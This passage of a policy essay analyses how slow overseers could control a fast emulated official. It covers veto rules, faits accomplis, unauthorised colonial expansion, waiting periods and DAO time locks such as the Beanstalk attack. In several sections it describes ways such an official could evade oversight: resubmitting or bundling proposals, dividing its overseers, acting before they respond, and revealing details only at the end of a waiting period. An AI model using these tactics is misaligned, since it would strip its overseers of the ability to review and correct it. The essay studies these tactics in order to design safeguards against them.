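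*Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) notes that the Senate told the President in June to end the war or seek authorisation, but that the resolution had no legal force. In September the Senate narrowly rejected another resolution (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*). Whoever was right about the law, a consent rule gives little protection if the official it restrains can decide whether the clock is running. At *s* = 100, an official would have 16 subjective years to find arguments that the clock isn't running. A city could avoid this dispute by having its bank stop the payments on day 60 unless the council had approved them.

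### How often Congress overturns rules

*FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), lists 43 rules that Congress has overturned under the Act since 1996, the latest in April 2026. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counts 23 of these in the current Congress up to mid-October.

Agencies had submitted 92,249 rules to GAO by 20 January 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules*, so Congress has overturned about one in 2,100 of them. The share of all rules is a little lower, because agencies do not submit every rule. By March 2025, members had introduced more than 500 resolutions, and 22 had become law (Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*).

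Disapproval is rare partly because both chambers must pass the resolution, and then the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Presidents have vetoed 17 resolutions, 11 of them under Joe Biden, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Of the 43 resolutions that succeeded, 41 came in 2001, 2017, 2021 or 2025, each the first year of a President who had replaced one from the other party. Congress is therefore unlikely to block an agency's rules until the President who supports them leaves office, which could be 400 subjective years away for an official at *s* = 100.

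Overseers can also reopen old decisions, because the 60 days start when a decision is submitted. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* reports that the Trump administration has submitted Biden-era actions as rules so that Congress can overturn them. The rule that Congress overturned in April 2026 dated from January 2023. A city could reopen a fast official's old decisions in the same way, but residents who had relied on them could never be sure those decisions would stand.

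### Rarity and deterrence

Vetoes may be rare because overseers cannot stop bad decisions, or because officials avoid proposing anything their overseers would stop, in which case the veto works without being used. The number of vetoes does not show which is true, but their timing helps. If agencies had feared the Congressional Review Act, they would have avoided rules that the next President's party was likely to reject. Congress overturned 15 rules in 2017 and 22 in 2025, so either the threat did not deter those agencies or they thought the risk worth taking.

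But agencies submitted 1,971 rules in 2024, and those from the last months of the year could still be challenged in 2025. Most of these survived, even though Congress and the President both wanted repeals. Some were too minor or too popular to attack, and agencies may have written others more cautiously than they wanted to. Lawmakers also had limited time, and the current Congress had passed only 121 laws of any kind by mid-October 2026.

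With an emulated official, a city could collect better evidence of whether a veto works by keeping the official's abandoned drafts. If the official often dropped proposals after noting that the mayor would reject them, the mayor's veto was working even if she never used it. However, the official would have to keep honest notes, knowing that the mayor might read them.

### A model of an overseer who can only reject

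*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an overseer who can accept or reject an agency's proposal but not rewrite it. Examples are courts and the White House office that reviews draft regulations. The agency first decides whether to propose a regulation and, if so, how much visible effort (*v*) and hidden effort (*h*) to put into it. A court can see whether the agency compiled a detailed record and answered objections, for example, but may not be able to judge the agency's scientific analysis.

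Visible effort *v* and hidden effort *h* both improve the regulation's quality, *f*(*v*, *h*), with diminishing returns, and together they cost the agency *c*(*v* + *h*). The overseer sees *v*, works out how much hidden effort an agency in that position would choose, and approves the regulation if its expected quality is at least *q*, the value she puts on keeping things as they are. The agency never proposes a regulation it expects her to reject, because it would waste its effort, so the model has no vetoes, even when oversight changes every regulation.

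The agency also values quality, so it puts in some hidden effort without being told to. But the more visible effort the overseer demands, the more each extra hour costs the agency and the less hidden effort it makes. For example, suppose quality is 2√*v* + 2√*h* and cost is (*v* + *h*)²/4, where *v* is visible effort and *h* is hidden effort, both in units of ten weeks, and the overseer insists on a quality of 4.87.

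| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Overseer requires 4.87 | 37.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 4.87 | 4.00 | 0.87 |
| Same total effort, split evenly | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 5.66 | 4.00 | 1.66 |

Oversight raises the regulation's quality from 4.00 to 4.87 but wastes some of the effort, since an even split between visible and hidden work would give 5.66. The agency cannot credibly promise the even split. If the overseer saw 20 weeks of visible work, she would expect only about six weeks of hidden work and a quality of 4.37, so she would reject the regulation.

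Oversight can also prevent good regulations. If the agency values the existing situation at 1.00, it will propose nothing rather than accept 0.87, although both sides would prefer the regulation with the even split. Because the agency also loses in this case, it has no motive to hide its work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favour making the overseer more expert and disclosure easier over forcing agencies to disclose.

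Whether the public gains from oversight depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency shares the public's goals but is lazy (slack), the public does best with an overseer who is harder to please than the public, as long as the agency doesn't give up. If the agency works hard but wants different things from the public (drift), and its effort uses resources the public needs, oversight helps only when it makes the agency give up. Otherwise the overseer accepts a regulation that is only just as good as the existing situation, and the public ends up worse off because it also loses the resources spent on the effort.

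### The model with a fast agency

At *s* = 100, the 40 weeks of effort in the example take less than three calendar days. If the drawback of effort is that it delays other work, that drawback almost disappears. The simplest argument for a fast official is that the agency would then do more of both kinds of work, and its own preferred regulation would probably satisfy the overseer.

The burden of effort may not fall so far, however. If the official always has another useful task, an hour on one regulation is still an hour lost to another. Speed also makes record-keeping faster, but consultation still moves at the residents' pace. If the overseer sees the record but not the conversations, the official can meet her standard with paperwork and consult fewer people. The model does not cover this, because it sets the same burden for both kinds of effort.

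An overseer used to human agencies might also be too impressed by a long record, which a fast official can write overnight. She would need to check the reasoning in a few places instead of judging the record by its length.

Speed changes oversight most when an agency wants the wrong things. At human speed, a demanding overseer may make a bad regulation too much trouble to propose, but this deterrent disappears when extra effort is almost no burden. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, that does little harm because more effort always makes a regulation better for the overseer too. They warn, however, that their analysis may not apply to an agency whose main goals the overseer finds objectionable. An official at such an agency could use its extra decades to make a harmful rule look harmless.

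### Overload, bundling and resubmission

The model has one proposal and one decision, but a fast official could make many proposals and try again whenever it lost. This could overload the overseer even if the official didn't intend it. Congress has overturned 23 rules in about 21 months, or roughly two every 60 days. Congress can move faster, and six of its disapprovals became law on one day in May 2025. But GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) notes that each resolution can target only one rule, so rejecting 200 rules would take 200 resolutions in each chamber.

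Limiting the number of open proposals would help. If the mayor can study ten proposals in 60 days, the city could allow only ten to be open at once. The official would then have a reason to spend its extra time choosing the best ten of its 200 ideas. Governments can already reduce the flow. The European Commission (2026) reports that it reviewed the delegated and implementing acts due in 2026 and gave 30% of them lower priority.

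An official limited to ten proposals has an incentive to make each one bigger. It might combine a popular cut in parking charges with an unpopular rule that lets the planning office meet in private. A resolution under the Congressional Review Act must overturn a whole rule, so Congress would have to accept or reject both parts of a package like this. A city could limit each proposal to one subject, though people would argue about what counts as one. It could also let the mayor strike out single clauses, but she might then remove the safety conditions from a permit and approve a version nobody proposed.

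An official can wear an overseer down by resubmitting vetoed rules. If a rejected rule takes the official a subjective month to redraft, the new version could arrive about seven hours after the veto. Under a consent rule the mayor could leave it unopened, but under a deadline veto she has to block every version in time, because any one she misses takes effect. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue an overturned rule in "substantially the same form", unless a later law allows it. That wording is vague, and a fast official could compare hundreds of versions to find one that looked different and did the same thing. A strict reading would also cause problems, because an agency that fixed the one fault Congress disliked might still need a new law. A simpler limit would bar any proposal on the same subject for six calendar months unless the mayor invited one, which would still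 allow corrections that both sides want.

### Consent in an emergency

A consent rule does the most harm when a decision is urgent. Suppose a dam starts to fail at three in the morning, and an evacuation needs the mayor's approval. A human official might take 100 minutes to compare routes and write the order, and the city might need another 40 to wake the mayor and explain. An emulated official at *s* = 100 would write the order in one minute, but waking the mayor and explaining would still take 40. The rule adds 40% to the human official's time but makes the emulated official's 41 times as long, which removes most of the benefit of speed.

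The city could let the official order the evacuation at once, but the order would lapse after six hours unless the mayor consented. Someone other than the official would have to decide what counts as urgent, because an official could easily use an urgency clause to avoid scrutiny. The EU's Ombudsman found maladministration in three cases where the Commission used such clauses to skip impact assessments, though the Commission defends its decisions (MLex's *EU Commission defends urgent lawmaking in response to watchdog probe* (2026)). Six hours would also give the official 25 subjective days of unapproved power, so the order should cover only the evacuation. For decisions too serious to make without consent, the city could keep a deputy mayor awake and on call. If she could answer in five minutes, the residents' delay would fall from 40 minutes to five.

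## Acting before overseers can respond

A mayor can refuse consent to an official's action only before it happens. Afterwards, she may face a fait accompli, a change that overseers must either accept or go to some trouble to reverse. If a planning official lets a developer demolish a protected building, the council can fine the developer and tighten the rules, but it cannot bring the building back. Human officials sometimes present their overseers with faits accomplis, and presidents and armies do the same to others. An emulated official running at 100 times human speed could also make many more decisions that depended on the change than a human official could before anyone responded to it.

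### Decisions per response

A decision cycle is the time an actor needs to notice a change, decide and act. Overseers often have long cycles because several people have to do something in turn. Suppose a complaint takes four days to reach a city council, the council needs five days to meet and vote, and the city's lawyers take a day to issue the order. The official can go on deciding throughout those ten days. The number of decisions it can make is:

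*N* = *s* × *T* / *t*

*T* is the overseer's response time in calendar days, and *t* is the number of subjective days the official needs per decision. At *s* = 100, with *T* = 10 and *t* = 5, the official makes 200 decisions before the order arrives, while a human official makes two. The table uses *t* = 5 throughout.

| Overseer's response time | *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
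| 1 day | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 days | 2 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 60 days | 12 | 60 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 13.7 months, the median US appeal against an agency | 83 | 417 | 8,300 | 83,000 |

An overseer would have to respond within *t*/*s* days (72 minutes at *s* = 100) to answer each decision before the next one.

*N* counts decisions but does not measure the damage they do. If the official issues 200 unrelated parking permits, the council has 200 small problems that it can deal with separately. The problems are harder to deal with if each decision builds on the one before, because an order against the first then disturbs the other 199.

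The best-known theory of contests between fast and slow decision-makers comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. He described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting (interpreting what one sees in the light of experience), deciding and acting. A pilot who goes round the loop faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation, so the opponent's moves respond to a situation that no longer exists. Similarly, the council's order against the first of 200 decisions would respond to a situation that the later decisions had already changed.

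Boyd's critics doubt how much the loop explains. The aviation historian Michael Hankins considers it so vague that supporters and opponents can both find what they want in it. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a long study of Boyd's ideas, thinks popular accounts overrate speed and that Boyd cared more about how well a fighter understands what is happening.

The comparison with public office is also loose, because a council that reacts late can still dismiss the official, while a pilot who reacts too late may die. The official may not complete 200 full loops in ten days either. If nothing it can observe changes in that time, it observes once and acts on that observation 200 times, so a mistake in the observation would affect every decision.

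### How an agency can divide the people who made the law

Even overseers who notice a change at once may be unable to reverse it. McCubbins and colleagues explained why in 1989 with a model of a three-member legislature that regulates air pollution. The members disagree about how strict the rules should be and how far they should favour existing factories over new ones. Each possible policy is a point on a map with these two questions as its axes, and each member prefers policies closer to their favourite point.

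One of the three members chairs the pollution committee, and only she can propose a new law. The other two can vote for her bill or for keeping the current policy, and the bill passes with two votes. She therefore looks for bills that one other member likes slightly better than the current policy, and picks the one closest to what she wants.

The paper shows this in a drawing without numbers. The table gives an invented example that follows the same rules, with the three favourite points 10 units from one another. A smaller distance means a happier member.

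| Policy | Distance from the chair's favourite | Distance from Member 1's favourite | Distance from Member 2's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 12.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| The law that the chair and Member 1 pass | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| What the agency does instead | 8.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The chair's best new bill | 4.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 |

Under the old policy, the chair can win Member 1's vote with a bill 3 units from her favourite point, but winning Member 2's vote would take a bill 5 units from it, so she makes a deal with Member 1. The agency then carries out a different policy, which is within 4 units of Member 1's favourite point. If the chair proposes the original law again, Member 1 votes against it because it would move policy back to 7 units from his favourite point. Member 2 also prefers the agency's policy, so the chair loses.

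Her best remaining choice is a new bill that Member 2 will support. The bill passes and leaves her slightly worse off than the original law did. Member 1, who liked what the agency had done, is also worse off than under the law he voted for, ending up 8.7 units from his favourite point. Everyone in the example knows exactly what the agency did, so better monitoring would not have helped.

The paper also applies the idea to the House, the Senate and the President, each of whom can block a law. The policies they each prefer form the corners of a triangle. If the agency moves policy from one point inside the triangle to another, any correction makes at least one of the three worse off, and that one will block it. If the agency moves policy outside the triangle, all three can agree on a correction, but they bargain from the new position and will probably not return to the old law. Meanwhile,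 people who benefit from the agency's policy have time to organise in its defence.

McCubbins and colleagues think that something like this happened to American air pollution law. Courts ruled that the government had to prevent clean air from getting significantly dirtier, which the coalition behind the 1970 law had arguably not expected. They argue that Congress and the President could not substantially undo the change and could only alter procedures to protect themselves from further surprises. In this case a court moved the policy, and the argument depends on the researchers' own account of what each side wanted.

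The model does not depend on speed. A human agency that makes one well-placed change can divide its overseers for years. But a fast official would change policy more often, and some changes would divide the council even if the official did not intend it. If the official adopted one new policy each subjective month, a council that met every fortnight would face about 47 new policies at each meeting, and each might have the support of a different group of councillors.

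The model assumes the agency and the legislators deal with each other only once. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings allow more complicated outcomes. Member 1 might refuse to profit from the agency's disobedience if he expected it to hurt him next time. Legislators can also block many departures from the law in a single spending bill, so that each gives up a change he likes to stop several he doesn't. A council could do the same with a fast official if it meets often enough for the official to care what happens at the next meeting.

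### Presidents who act first

McCubbins and colleagues add that a president is better placed than Congress to respond when an agency disobeys, because he can fire its head or issue an order without the approval of either chamber. The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell developed the same point into a theory of presidential power in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999). They argue that the US Constitution leaves the limits of the presidency vague, and that presidents gain power by acting first and leaving others to respond.

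An executive order can take effect when the president signs it. To undo it, Congress usually has to pass a law over his veto, and the same is true of an agency rule he supports. A court can strike the order down, but only after someone sues, and judges depend on the executive branch to carry out their rulings. Moe and Howell acknowledge that presidents face limits. A president who goes too far may provoke Congress into acting, so he has reason to choose changes that divide it.

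Presidents can act before Congress responds even though they think no faster than its members, because one person can decide in an afternoon what 535 people might debate for a year. A single mayor can likewise decide faster than a council of nine. A fast emulated official overseen by a group would have this advantage as well as the extra time it gains from thinking faster.

Courts can be much quicker than legislatures. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on 2 June, 55 days later, and Truman returned the mills. At *s* = 100, an official would have lived 15 years in those 55 days and could have made 1,100 decisions that each took five subjective days.

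Truman could return the mills easily because the companies' own managers had kept running them and little had changed inside. If the government had broken up the companies and sold the furnaces, the same ruling would have been far harder to carry out. This suggests that slow overseers can still be effective if the official leaves things in a state they can restore.

### Seizures of land

Governments also act first against one another. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares three ways an armed criminal could get a rich man's wallet. He could shoot the man and take it, threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The third is a fait accompli. It works only for limited gains, because a victim who loses too much has nothing left to protect by accepting the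 loss.

According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that persuaded a country to give up territory. The article calls these numbers slightly misleading, and the count of 13 would leave out any government that gave way to a private threat before anyone announced it.

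The 112 cases also don't show how often the land stayed with the country that took it. Altman's slides give some evidence about islands. States have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only one seizure, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, led to a war. Britain retook the islands within 74 days, and about 900 people from both sides died. In the other cases the victim did not think the island was worth a war, although it may have protested or recovered the island in some other way.

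*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole countries became rarer after 1945, while attempts to take small pieces remained common. Challengers increasingly chose places with few people and no soldiers, but some still misjudged the response. According to a notice of Altman's new book, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he has since collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars after 1945.

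City officials have less freedom than states, because a city has courts, a budget and usually the power to dismiss its officials, whereas no court can reliably order an army to leave an island. But a city council faces a similar calculation when an unauthorised change is small. Suppose each change costs residents $3,000 and a special council meeting costs $10,000, so no single change is worth a meeting. A human official who made two changes in ten days would cost residents $6,000, while a fast one that made 200 in the same period would cost them $600,000. The council should therefore add up the changes before deciding whether to meet. It would also need the power to reverse them together, which Congress lacks under the Congressional Review Act.

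### Officers beyond the reach of the capital

Colonial governors and army officers are a closer comparison, because they worked for the people they surprised. Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people on the edges of empires began nearly a quarter of the great powers' territorial expansions without permission from their capitals. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* covers successful expansions by nine great powers from 1816 to 2014. Of the 251 he could classify, 55 (22%) were unauthorised, including France's annexation of Tahiti in 1842 and Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1932.

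Many of these officers could not have gotten a quick answer even if they had wanted one. In 1850, when the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur region for Russia, a reply to a message sent from Saint Petersburg took at least five months. An official at *s* = 100 would wait five subjective months for an answer that took 36 hours.

General Andrew Jackson's invasion of Spanish Florida in 1818 shows how a commander can finish an operation before an order to stop can reach him. Jackson attacked the fort at St Marks on 6 April, and the news reached Washington on 4 May, according to the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*. An order to stop sent that day would have arrived on 1 June if it had taken as long to travel. Jackson had proclaimed his occupation of Pensacola, the Spanish capital of West Florida, on 29 May. *Inadvertent Expansion* classes the invasion as unauthorised, though Jackson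 later claimed that President Monroe had approved it. Spain agreed to give up Florida the following year.

The spread of the telegraph allows a rough test of whether faster communication helps capitals control their agents. Anderson recorded whether each territory had a telegraph station connected to the global network when a great power acquired it.

| Conditions in the territory | Share of expansions that were unauthorised |
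|---|---|
| No telegraph station | 38% |
| Telegraph station | 8% |
| Little risk of conflict with a strong state | 32% |
| Considerable risk of conflict with a strong state | 9% |

Telegraphs spread as empires changed in other ways, so part of the difference might have another cause. After Anderson controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, the expanding country's power and institutions, and several other factors, a telegraph station was still associated with a 23 percentage point lower probability of unauthorised expansion. His data leave out attempts that failed or that the capital rejected, so they do not show how often an unauthorised conquest survived. They may also undercount unauthorised expansions, because leaders had reasons to hide that they had lost control.

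In 1878 the British colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, complained about his representative in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." The representative went on to start a war with the Zulu kingdom. But ten of the unauthorised expansions happened in territories connected by telegraph, six of them during the First World War. In Manchuria, Tokyo could not make its officers obey even though it could communicate with them. *Inadvertent Expansion* also points out that capitals still relied on their agents for news from the frontier, and that agents could ignore their orders, which one French commander in Algeria recommended burning unread.

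The telegraph evidence supports one part of the decision-cycle argument, because a shorter *T* went with fewer surprises. But the telegraph shortened the time messages spent travelling. A city can already reach an emulated official in a second, and most of *T* is the time people need to read, meet and agree, which a faster line would not shorten.

Anderson also explains why officers on the frontier and ministers in the capital wanted different things. The officers faced the local threat every day, so waiting seemed dangerous, while ministers had the whole empire to consider and preferred caution. An emulated official and its council could end up wanting different things for a similar reason, even in the same city. If residents complained about a dangerous crossing and the council took two days to approve a traffic light, the official would spend more than six subjective months reading about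 the crossing. It might sincerely come to believe that the council was neglecting its duty.

### Why capitals accepted what they had not ordered

When news of an unauthorised conquest arrived, ministers could give the land back, but Anderson finds three reasons why they often didn't. The army had already spent the money and lost the soldiers, so keeping the territory seemed to require less money and fewer lives than taking it would have. The public and politicians at home often supported their countrymen, whoever had started the trouble. And ministers feared that retreat would make the country look weak. In the Amur case, Tsar Nicholas I declared that a Russian flag, once raised, must never come down.

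Agents knew about these pressures and sometimes added to them. For his 1890 expedition into what became Rhodesia, Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families so that the government would find it harder to abandon them. Ministers who accepted a conquest had little reason to punish the person responsible, since a public quarrel would draw attention to their own lack of control, and many offenders received rewards instead.

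A city council would face milder versions of the same pressures. If an official built a playground with money meant for drains, the council would already have lost the money, and no councillor would want to be seen demolishing the playground. These pressures exist whatever the official's speed. An official at *s* = 100 could decide on the playground in an hour, but parents would not defend it until it was built.

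Governments did sometimes refuse to accept what their agents had done. In 1835 Britain gave up the Transkei region of South Africa, partly because ministers thought it worthless and partly because of public anger at the treatment of its people. In 1893 the incoming US president, Grover Cleveland, refused to annex Hawaii after a coup that the American consul had helped to organise. Anderson considers the risk of conflict with a strong state the most important reason for refusal. Overseers can therefore resist a fait accompli, but they are more likely to do so when accepting it would seriously harm their own interests.

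### When speed makes reversal harder

Overseers who consider only costs will reverse a change when leaving it in place would do more harm than the cost of undoing it. An official's speed matters if the cost of undoing a change grows with the number of later decisions. Suppose an official redraws the boundaries that determine which school each child attends, without asking the council. The council would pay $50,000 to have the old boundaries back. Each later decision that relies on the new boundaries, such as moving a teacher or closing a classroom, costs $500 to undo.

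The council will restore the old boundaries if fewer than 100 such decisions have been made. Each decision takes five subjective days, so an official at *s* = 100 makes 100 of them in five calendar days, while a human official would need 500. If the council takes ten days to respond, the human official has made two decisions, which would cost $1,000 to undo, and the fast official has made 200, which would cost $100,000. The council would therefore reverse the human official's change but accept the fast official's, even if its opinion of the change were the same in both cases.

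The result depends on the $500. If all 200 decisions are database entries that nobody has acted on, the city could restore yesterday's version for almost nothing. Undoing them becomes expensive once teachers have signed leases near their new schools and parents have bought uniforms. People do these things at human speed, and ten days might be too short for many of them to act. A fast official can therefore make decisions much faster than it can make them expensive to undo, unless the decisions themselves destroy or give away something.

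Who must agree to a reversal matters as much as what the reversal costs. If one auditor can suspend a decision within a day, the official makes 20 decisions before the auditor acts, instead of 200. The 1989 model gives another reason to prefer a single person, because the official then has no coalition to split. But one person can be wrong, biased or ill, which is partly why cities have councils. If the auditor could suspend decisions only until the council met, the city would benefit from her speed without giving her the final word, but her mistakes would still halt the official's work.

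Some acts need no help from anyone outside the computer system, while others need a lot. The table compares five acts a city official might carry out.

| Act | What it has to wait for | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a confidential file | Almost nothing | Impossible once people have copied it |
| Paying a supplier | The bank | Hard if the supplier spends the money |
| Changing school boundaries in a database | Almost nothing | Easy until families and schools act on it |
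| Appointing a head of department | A person who accepts the job | Possible, with compensation |
| Demolishing a building | A contractor, workers and machines | Impossible |

Publishing the file takes effect immediately and cannot be undone, so it is the worst case for a slow overseer. Demolition cannot be undone either, but the council has until the machines arrive to respond, and the official's speed hardly changes when they arrive.

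### Acts that wait for other people

The formula for *N* assumes that the official can go from one decision to the next without waiting. If each decision has to wait *w* calendar days for somebody else before the next one can build on it, the number of decisions in a chain falls to:

*N* = *T* / (*w* + *t*/*s*)

This is the limit behind Amdahl's law, applied to a chain of decisions. The table again uses *T* = 10 and *t* = 5.

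| Wait for other people after each decision | *s* = 1 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 109 | 214 |
| 1 day | 1.7 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 week | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If a clerk needs a day to carry out each decision, an official at *s* = 100 gets through nine or ten in the council's ten-day response time, fewer than six times as many as a human official. If each decision needs a court's permission or a builder's work, the official will rarely get beyond the second. Replacing the clerk with software that takes an hour would lengthen the chain more than elevenfold, while making the official ten times faster would barely lengthen it. A city that worries about its official's speed should therefore also consider how much of its other work it has automated.

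The formula describes one chain, but while the official waits for a builder to finish one school, it could sign contracts for 50 others. Construction would still take as long as the builders needed, but the city might owe compensation as soon as the contracts took effect, so reversing them could cost the council money even before construction began. Human officials can also sign contracts quickly, but they need time to prepare them. A fast official could prepare all 50 in a day, which at *s* = 100 gives it two subjective days for each.

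The people who slow an official down can also question or block a decision. A lawyer checking a contract may refuse to approve it, and a demolition contractor who receives an order late on a Friday may call the council to ask whether it is genuine. Software that checks only for the right signature would go ahead with the demolition if the order had one.

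## Waiting periods between decision and effect

A waiting period is a required interval of calendar time between a decision and its effect. The demolition software could impose one by holding every order for a fixed number of days, say fifteen, before sending it to a contractor. The building would stay up while the council, the neighbours or a court considered the order, however fast the official ran and however many decisions it made. An official at *s* = 100 would live about four subjective years in those fifteen days, but it could not have the building demolished any sooner.

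### Procedure as a source of delay

Politicians struggle to reverse a policy that is already in place, so McCubbins and colleagues see administrative procedure as a way to warn them in time, by forcing agencies to move slowly and publicly. An agency making a rule by the formal route must announce that it is considering a change and ask for views. Often it must also publish a provisional rule and ask again. It then holds a hearing, where opponents can cross-examine witnesses, and records its evidence and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Legislators can intervene at any point in this process, while the old policy is still in force and nobody has begun to benefit from the new one.

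McCubbins and colleagues describe this delay as "costly to all". In a poll for a 1977 Senate report, about a thousand lawyers who practised before eight federal commissions named undue delay as a major problem more often than any other. Congress and successive presidents still ignored advice to speed up the process, which McCubbins and colleagues attribute to the political value of delay. Their evidence also fits other explanations, since they acknowledge that courts demanded many of the procedures to protect individual rights.

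An official at *s* = 100 would finish its part of this work so quickly that the same procedure would give politicians far less warning. A city would have to set a waiting period in law to give them as much time as they had when human officials did the work.

### Merger notification

American companies could once complete a merger in secret and leave the government to challenge it afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers with the Department of Justice, says people called these "midnight deals". In the best-known example, El Paso Natural Gas, the only supplier of gas to California, bought a pipeline company that wanted to sell there too. The government sued, and according to an FTC speech, after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay". The separation took another ten years.

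Some earlier programmes required companies to report mergers but let them go ahead at once. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added a wait. According to the FTC's *FY24 HSR Annual Report for Transmittal to Congress*, companies must usually wait 30 days after filing, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. The reviewing agency can end the wait early. It can also make a "second request" for information, which extends the wait until the companies have supplied it and the agency has had more time to study it.

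Most mergers wait without anyone investigating them. In fiscal year 2024 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 184 of 2,031 reported deals, according to A&O Shearman's *HSR in transition*. Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report* counts 41 second requests among 2,006 deals the following year. These figures show how many harmless deals the law delays, but they understate what it achieves because they leave out any harmful mergers that companies dropped because they expected a review.

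Early release shortens that delay. The agencies stopped granting it in February 2021 and resumed in February 2025, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. In a city, an auditor who cleared a harmless permit on the first day would spare the applicant a two-week wait. But she would have to read it first, and many requests for early release might push her to approve permits without opening the files, the way Cigna's doctors signed denials.

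### Public contracts and suspended decisions

In 1996 an Austrian ministry chose a supplier for a motorway data system and signed the contract the same day. The losing bidders learned of it from the press, too late to stop the contract, and could only seek damages. In its 1999 *Alcatel Austria* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states must give losing bidders a way to have the choice of supplier set aside before the contract is signed.

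The EU then set a minimum length for the gap in Directive 2007/66/EC, which requires public authorities to wait at least ten calendar days after sending bidders the decision electronically, and generally fifteen if they send it by other means, before signing the contract. The notice must summarise the reasons for the decision. If a bidder asks for a review in that time, the authority cannot sign until the review body has ruled either on the complaint or on whether the contract should stay on hold. This standstill can be short because the notice goes to the people who know the contract best and have the strongest motive to look for a mistake.

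An appeal can also suspend a decision that an authority has already issued, which lets the affected person extend the wait. In German administrative law, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an order until the dispute ends. The exceptions include taxes, urgent police measures and cases where the authority gives written reasons for immediate enforcement, although a court can restore the suspension. A neighbour's challenge to a building permit does not suspend it either, so the neighbour must separately ask for construction to stop.

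Suspension protects people from orders that take something away. It would have let Australians who disputed Robodebt demands keep their money, but it would do nothing for the homeowner whose extension the official refused, because suspending a refusal does not create a permit. It also rewards people who appeal only to gain time. An emulated official could write reasons for immediate enforcement in every case with almost no effort, so a court would have to check them.

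### Time locks and the Beanstalk theft

The decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is the closest existing parallel to an official whose decisions take effect through software. A DAO's members vote, usually with tokens that anyone can buy, on how to run programs and spend money held on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In many DAOs, a program then carries out the result automatically. A time lock makes the program wait before it does so.

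Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain. Nine of the 24 had no delay between a proposal's approval and its execution, and the other 15 waited one to three days. During the wait, members who dislike a change can take their money out, and someone with the power to cancel the proposal can still do so. Aave, a lending service, cancelled nine proposals after they passed.

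The delay helps only if somebody uses it. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to push through a malicious proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. One of the successful attacks hit a DAO whose veto-holder did nothing. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar lapse at Indexed Finance, where an attacker sold his tokens before voting closed. The rules then allowed anyone to cancel his proposal, but nobody did, and the other members only narrowly voted it down.

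A 24-hour wait failed to protect Beanstalk users' money. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a steady value, and its emergency route let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal 24 hours after its submission. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which a borrower receives and repays within a single transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy a two-thirds majority and carry out a proposal that sent them the project's funds. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, puts the theft of users' assets at about $77 million.

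The 24 hours had passed, but members could not have used them to inspect the plan because, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the program that the proposal would run was not yet on the blockchain when the attacker submitted it. There was also no wait between gaining votes and using them. An emulated official could similarly leave overseers little time to review a plan by publishing an outline on the first day of a fifteen-day wait and the details on the last, after almost four subjective years of further work. A city should therefore start the waiting period only when overseers can read the final text, and restart it after any change.

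### Calculating the length of the wait

Existing waits range from a day to two months. A simple model shows what the right length depends on. Each day of waiting costs *c*, because residents go without whatever the decision would provide. The decision is bad with probability *p*, and a bad decision that takes effect causes a loss *L*. Overseers find a bad decision at a daily rate *h*, so the chance that they have not found it after *d* days is *e*^(−*hd*). The expected cost of a wait of *d* days is:

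cost = *c* × *d* + *p* × *L* × *e*^(−*hd*)

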